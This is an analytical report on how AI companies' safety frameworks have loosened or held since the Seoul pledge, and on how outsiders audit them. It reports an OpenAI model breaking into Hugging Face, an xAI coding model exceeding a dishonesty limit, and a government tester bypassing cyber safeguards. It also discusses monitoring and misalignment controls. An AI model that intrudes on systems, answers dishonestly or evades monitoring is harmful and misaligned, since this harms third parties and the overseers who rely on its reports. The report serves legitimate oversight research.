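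Some of OpenAI's practice is now stricter than its published framework. According to Constantin, the company requires continuous monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning (training by reward), which takes roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it underestimated what the model could do. Outsiders know about the new rule from an announcement, and OpenAI could drop the rule without editing its framework.

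### What survived of the Seoul pledge

The companies have kept some elements of the Seoul pledge better than others. The table includes outside testing because the pledge also asked companies to explain what role outsiders play.

| Element | What lasted | What thinned |
|---|---|---|
| A published framework | None of the twelve companies is known to have withdrawn its framework | Five have not issued a new version since February 2025 or earlier |
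| Named risks | Biological, chemical and cyber risks remain central | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list |
| Thresholds | Companies still define dangerous abilities | Google DeepMind and xAI removed numbers |
| Outside testing | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews in 2026 | OpenAI and xAI turned promises into options |
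| Stopping rules | OpenAI's version 2 still has "halt further development" at the Critical level | Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on its having a lead |

The changes to the named risks are partly a matter of definition. OpenAI dropped persuasion, arguing that it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz replied that the beta framework's Critical threshold had described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. He added that society's defences against persuasion didn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

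The Seoul pledge requires thresholds but not numbers, so Google DeepMind and xAI can still claim to meet it. Stopping rules are harder to reconcile with the pledge, because it has no exception for a company that is behind its competitors, and Anthropic promises to delay only when it is ahead. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds, and that a risk rivals would create anyway is not an intolerable one for Anthropic to take. The pledge allows that reading, but if every signatory adopted it, the promise to stop would bind only a clear leader.

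### The case for adaptation

On the favourable reading, companies loosened their rules because they learned that the rules were wrong. The argument for this reading is that early rules were badly calibrated, that one company pausing alone achieves little, and that strict triggers tempt companies to deny that a model is dangerous.

There is good evidence that some early rules were badly calibrated. OpenAI (2023) called the beta a "living document" and expected to learn from using it. One of its methods was to add protections to a model, then rerun the tests for dangerous abilities to check whether the protections worked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this "totally inadequate", because a model can refuse a direct question and still answer a user who tries harder. Version 2 has better methods.

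But learning should sometimes reveal that a rule was too weak. In version 3.0, Anthropic loosened 56 commitments and tightened four, which is hard to explain as the correction of random mistakes. A company that found a number to be wrong could have published a better one, but Google DeepMind and xAI replaced theirs with general phrases. They may have concluded that nobody yet knows how to choose a defensible number, in which case they could have said so. Stelling and colleagues allow for this explanation, since methods for measuring AI risk are much less mature than methods for governing a company.

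The argument against pausing alone is strongest for misuse. If a rival sells a model that helps with cyberattacks, attackers can use it, and the company that paused has lost money and influence for little benefit. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The premise is much weaker for harm that a company's own systems cause before release. No rival's product would have broken into Hugging Face in place of OpenAI's model. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for about two weeks and holding its largest planned training run. It later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It took these steps without a guarantee that anyone else would stop. This shows that pausing alone can be worthwhile, though a short pause doesn't prove that a company could sustain a year-long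 one.

The premise about temptation comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." A test result could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, and results are often ambiguous enough to argue either way. Karnofsky added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. xAI's claim that its dishonesty limit didn't apply to a coding model suggests how such pressure might work at other companies.

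If the pressure is real, companies could relieve it without removing the trigger by letting outside testers, who have less to lose from a positive result, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI and xAI made this harder by reducing the guaranteed role of outsiders. Anthropic took a step towards it in April 2026 with the Trust's power to request outside reviews.

Even if all three premises are true, they mostly justify changes to stopping rules. They don't explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming its councils or why Anthropic deleted its list of abilities to investigate, since neither promise could have forced a company to stop.

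### The case for erosion

The unfavourable reading is that companies keep a promise only while it is convenient. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, a frontier company needs investors and suppliers of computing power to pay for ever larger training runs, and these backers will not tolerate safety rules that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety must therefore act like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier, and it can change the rules because it wrote them.

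Karnofsky's account supports the premise about commercial pressure, but the two sides disagree on whether a company that gives way to it is correcting a mistake or breaking a promise. The prediction came before most of the changes, which makes it more persuasive than an explanation invented afterwards. Anthropic did drop its pause pledge, and xAI removed its limit on dishonesty after releasing a model that exceeded it.

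However, we would also expect companies to drop unilateral stopping rules under the adaptation reading, so the fact that they did so doesn't show which reading is right. The word "easily" is also doubtful, because Anthropic needed its board's approval and defended the decision in public at great length.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence against a strong version of the argument. OpenAI could have raised the "Critical" threshold before finishing its assessment, when the threshold was about to become extremely inconvenient. Instead, it applied the existing threshold, announced that Astra had crossed it, and accepted the need for stronger safeguards. OpenAI is still rewriting the framework, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if the threshold had survived the rewrite.

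Critics also point to the timing of revisions. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched the first model to need it, and Stelling and colleagues single out changes near major releases as especially hard to interpret. If a company launches six models a year, though, the eight-day periods before those launches cover 48 days, or about 13% of the year, so roughly one revision in eight would fall in such a period by chance. One case proves little, but a pattern across many revisions would be hard to dismiss as chance. Someone could look for such a pattern by comparing Zhu's dates for every version with a list of launches.

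Companies seem to add procedures and reports readily but loosen rules that could stop a release or let an outsider prove they had broken their word. This pattern fits the record better than the idea that all commitments weaken over time. The 2026 revisions by Meta and Google DeepMind count against that broader idea. The narrower pattern doesn't explain why OpenAI's halt rule has survived so far.

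### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both readings predict that companies will loosen some rules, so the useful evidence concerns what happened around each change.

| Evidence | If companies are adapting | If commitments are eroding |
|---|---|---|
| What replaced the old rule | Another rule that outsiders can check | Vaguer wording or nothing |
| Internal test results just before the edit | Often no model close to the limit | Usually a model about to cross it |
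| Why staff proposed the change | Evidence that the rule didn't reduce risk | The cost of complying |
| Competitors adopt equal protections | The company restores the stricter rule | The looser rule stays |

Anyone with both versions of a policy can check what replaced a rule. By that measure, the change to xAI's dishonesty limit looks like erosion, while Anthropic's move to regular Risk Reports looks more like adaptation.

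Test results and staff proposals are usually internal, so outsiders would need a regulator, a court case or a former employee to see them. They would also need to read the results and proposals together, because a model close to the limit would not by itself show bad faith. A company has most reason to examine a rule when it is about to apply. A memo from months earlier explaining why the rule was ineffective would help the company's case, and one that discussed only the launch date would hurt it.

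The test involving competitors could take years, but it is possible because Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. If a law or an agreement bound its rivals to the recommended protections, Anthropic's stated reason for not committing to them would no longer apply. It would then either restore them as commitments or need a new reason for leaving them out.

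OpenAI's rewrite should provide evidence sooner. An adapted framework would specify the safeguards that a Critical model needs, turn the monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident into commitments, and keep a stopping rule for models that those safeguards can't contain. If OpenAI instead raised the Critical threshold above Astra's abilities, or changed "halt further development" to something it may consider, that would be the clearest evidence yet for the erosion reading.

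## What comparing texts cannot show

With a copy of version 2, outsiders will be able to see whether OpenAI's rewritten framework keeps the requirement to halt development, but not how OpenAI interprets that requirement or whether its staff follow it. A company can change what a pledge requires in practice without editing the text, and an edit doesn't always mean that the company has changed what it does.

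ConductAtlas recorded what looks like a change in wording but not in practice on 19 August 2026, when OpenAI reorganised its Safety Standards page around three phases called Teach, Test and Share. OpenAI also replaced the April 2025 Preparedness Framework in the page's featured resources with newer posts. OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra thirteen days later, though a reader of the new page might have thought the framework had lapsed. The removal of tests on fine-tuned copies would be a more serious example, if the forum post on version 2 is right that OpenAI never ran them.

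A monitor that compares texts cannot detect a change in a policy's effect if the wording stays the same. The Midas Project has logged three disputes over such changes on its Watchtower dashboard.

### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

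It did not apply one of them. Version 2 requires protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. The dispute is whether this requirement covers every model rated High for cybersecurity, or only those that also have what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over a long period without human direction. Three passages in OpenAI's framework are relevant.

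| Passage | Wording | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber models | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | The critics': no mention of autonomy |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could get around OpenAI's controls | OpenAI's |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment report if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories" | Either |

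OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), and wrote that it had always intended the safeguards for models with both abilities and would make this clearer in a future version. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher reports that Adler and Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin.

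The critics have the stronger case on the wording, because the requirement itself is unconditional. But OpenAI's reading has some basis. If the third passage applied to every High model, OpenAI would have needed a misalignment report for each model it had treated as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

The model might have qualified even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The results in the safety report were mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, but it solved nothing on the security firm Irregular's test of planning multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it did not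 apply the same caution to autonomy. It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity after the fact, would not have been adequate for a misalignment report.

If OpenAI had instead edited the framework before the launch, adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the requirement, Zhu's method would have recorded a weakened commitment, and SB 53 might have required a published justification within 30 days. Explaining the rule in a safety report had the same practical effect, and it led to neither a recorded change nor a required justification. But if OpenAI had always meant the narrower rule, the policy did not change and the note was a useful clarification. Internal records from before the launch could show which account is right.

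Nobody has resolved the dispute publicly. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and the promised clarification had not appeared when OpenAI applied version 2 to Astra in September. By then there was another disagreement about the same document. After the Hugging Face breach, the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" the models involved had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires a halt. That judgment depends partly on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and the attack was "novel". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions.

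### Google's Deep Think and xAI's coding model

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

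The Midas Project asked whether Google had published safety evaluations of Deep Think. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

The first answer depends on Deep Think being the same model, which is possible because a system can score higher on puzzles by spending longer on each one. But Google's rule refers to an increase in performance, whatever the cause. The second answer might satisfy the rule, since the quoted wording requires Google to evaluate the model and doesn't mention publishing the results. Outsiders would then have to take Google's word that the tests were adequate.

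A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, so users would have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing and the jump in scores make this plausible, but Google's first answer contradicts it, and Gallagher reports no later explanation.

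xAI's dispute is over its claim that the limit on dishonest answers did not apply to Grok Code Fast 1, which had exceeded it, because the model was designed for coding. That would make sense if the rule's purpose were to protect people who rely on a chatbot for information. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts by itself. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, and its user often depends on its own report of what it did.

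Outsiders can judge the xAI case most easily, because the rule contained a number and MASK is a public test. The Google case depends on which model was running, and the OpenAI case depends on what the company meant in April 2025. In all three cases, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it covered, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a release.

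### Practice that changes under a fixed text

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made the monitoring of its own models stricter without editing version 2 of its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the rules for responding to alerts. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools.

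Someone comparing the February and November copies of version 2 would have found no difference. The new practice is closer to what critics thought the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it doesn't settle what the 2025 text meant.

A company's practice could also weaken while its published policy stays the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. An outsider can't tell from OpenAI's framework who is right, because it gives oversight to a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, and its text would be the same either way.

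### AI Watchman: testing what models refuse

Outsiders can check rules on what a model may say by testing the model itself, as AI Watchman does. Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public issues, and added 20 that Chinese censors often suppress. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics, fixed the version of each so that later edits would not affect the results, and translated them into Chinese.

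Every two weeks, the system sends each Wikipedia article to OpenAI and DeepSeek models with the instruction "repeat after me:". A program searches the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and counts the refusals on each subject. Since the articles are neutral in tone, a refusal probably has more to do with the subject than the style.

The overall results match what outsiders already knew, which is some reason to trust the method. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of articles and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, consistent with OpenAI's announcement that the newer model would refuse less. On the Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

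The best-documented unannounced change is in how OpenAI's models respond to articles about abortion. GPT-5 had refused none of the articles in that category until the week of 2 September 2025, when it refused 20%. Two articles account for the rise, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so the category contains only about ten. GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose to 30% the following week. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September, but the researchers describe any connection as speculation.

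To check whether the rise was chance, they sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Article | Result in the regular checks | Refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88, with evasive answers in the other 12 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" | Not refused | 0 |

The reruns show that GPT-4.1 reliably refused articles on abortion but did not refuse everything. They also reveal a weakness in the regular checks, which send each article only once. A model that refuses an article 75% of the time will still repeat the article in one check out of four, so a single result can mislead in either direction. All the reruns came after the rise, so there are none from August to compare them with. The evidence supports little more than the researchers' conclusion that refusals "did likely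 increase".

### Why a changed refusal is not a changed rule

Even a real increase in refusals may come from retraining. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns could also come from randomness or other system updates. GPT-4.1 answered 173 of the articles on some dates and refused them on others.

With 52 categories and several systems to watch, a few sharp rises are likely by chance, and a news story to match each one is easy to find. The team's other main example is a rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related content, from 20% to 60% in two weeks during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. Each topic has at most ten articles, so the rise could come from four articles or fewer. GPT-5's refusals did not rise at the same time, which suggests a change to one model more than a company-wide rule.

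A refusal count can also miss other forms of censorship. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat an article on Taiwan in English. When the researchers tried again in April, it produced a different text describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman leaves such substitutions out of its refusal rate, so a model that moved from refusing to rewriting would appear to have become more open.

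Repeating every request would reduce the noise but cost far more. The researchers estimate that weekly checks of three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that measuring the variation properly could cost a hundred times as much.

AI Watchman can't check whether companies keep their promises about testing or security, but testers with special access can check somewhat more. OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a prompt that got past GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards. This is evidence about how strong the safeguards were, but not about how OpenAI protects its model weights or monitors models that only its employees use.

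### What text and behaviour each reveal

| Question about a company | Comparing its texts | Testing its models |
|---|---|---|
| Did it loosen a written rule? | Yes, with the exact words | No |
| How does it interpret a rule? | Rarely, until a dispute forces it to explain | Sometimes, if a released model appears to break the rule |
| What will its models refuse? | Only what the usage policy prohibits on paper | Yes, for the subjects tested |
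| When did something change? | Between two captures | Between two rounds of tests, if the change exceeds the noise |
| Did it run the safety tests it promised? | No | No, though a surprising result can raise the question |
| Does it protect its weights and monitor internal use? | No | No |

The two methods work best together on a rule that is specific and concerns something outsiders can measure, as xAI's limit on dishonesty was. A diff would show whether xAI had loosened the limit, and a public benchmark would show whether a model exceeded it. Few commitments in the frameworks are like this. Most concern work inside the company, where outsiders depend on company reports, staff disclosures, or accidents to learn what happened.
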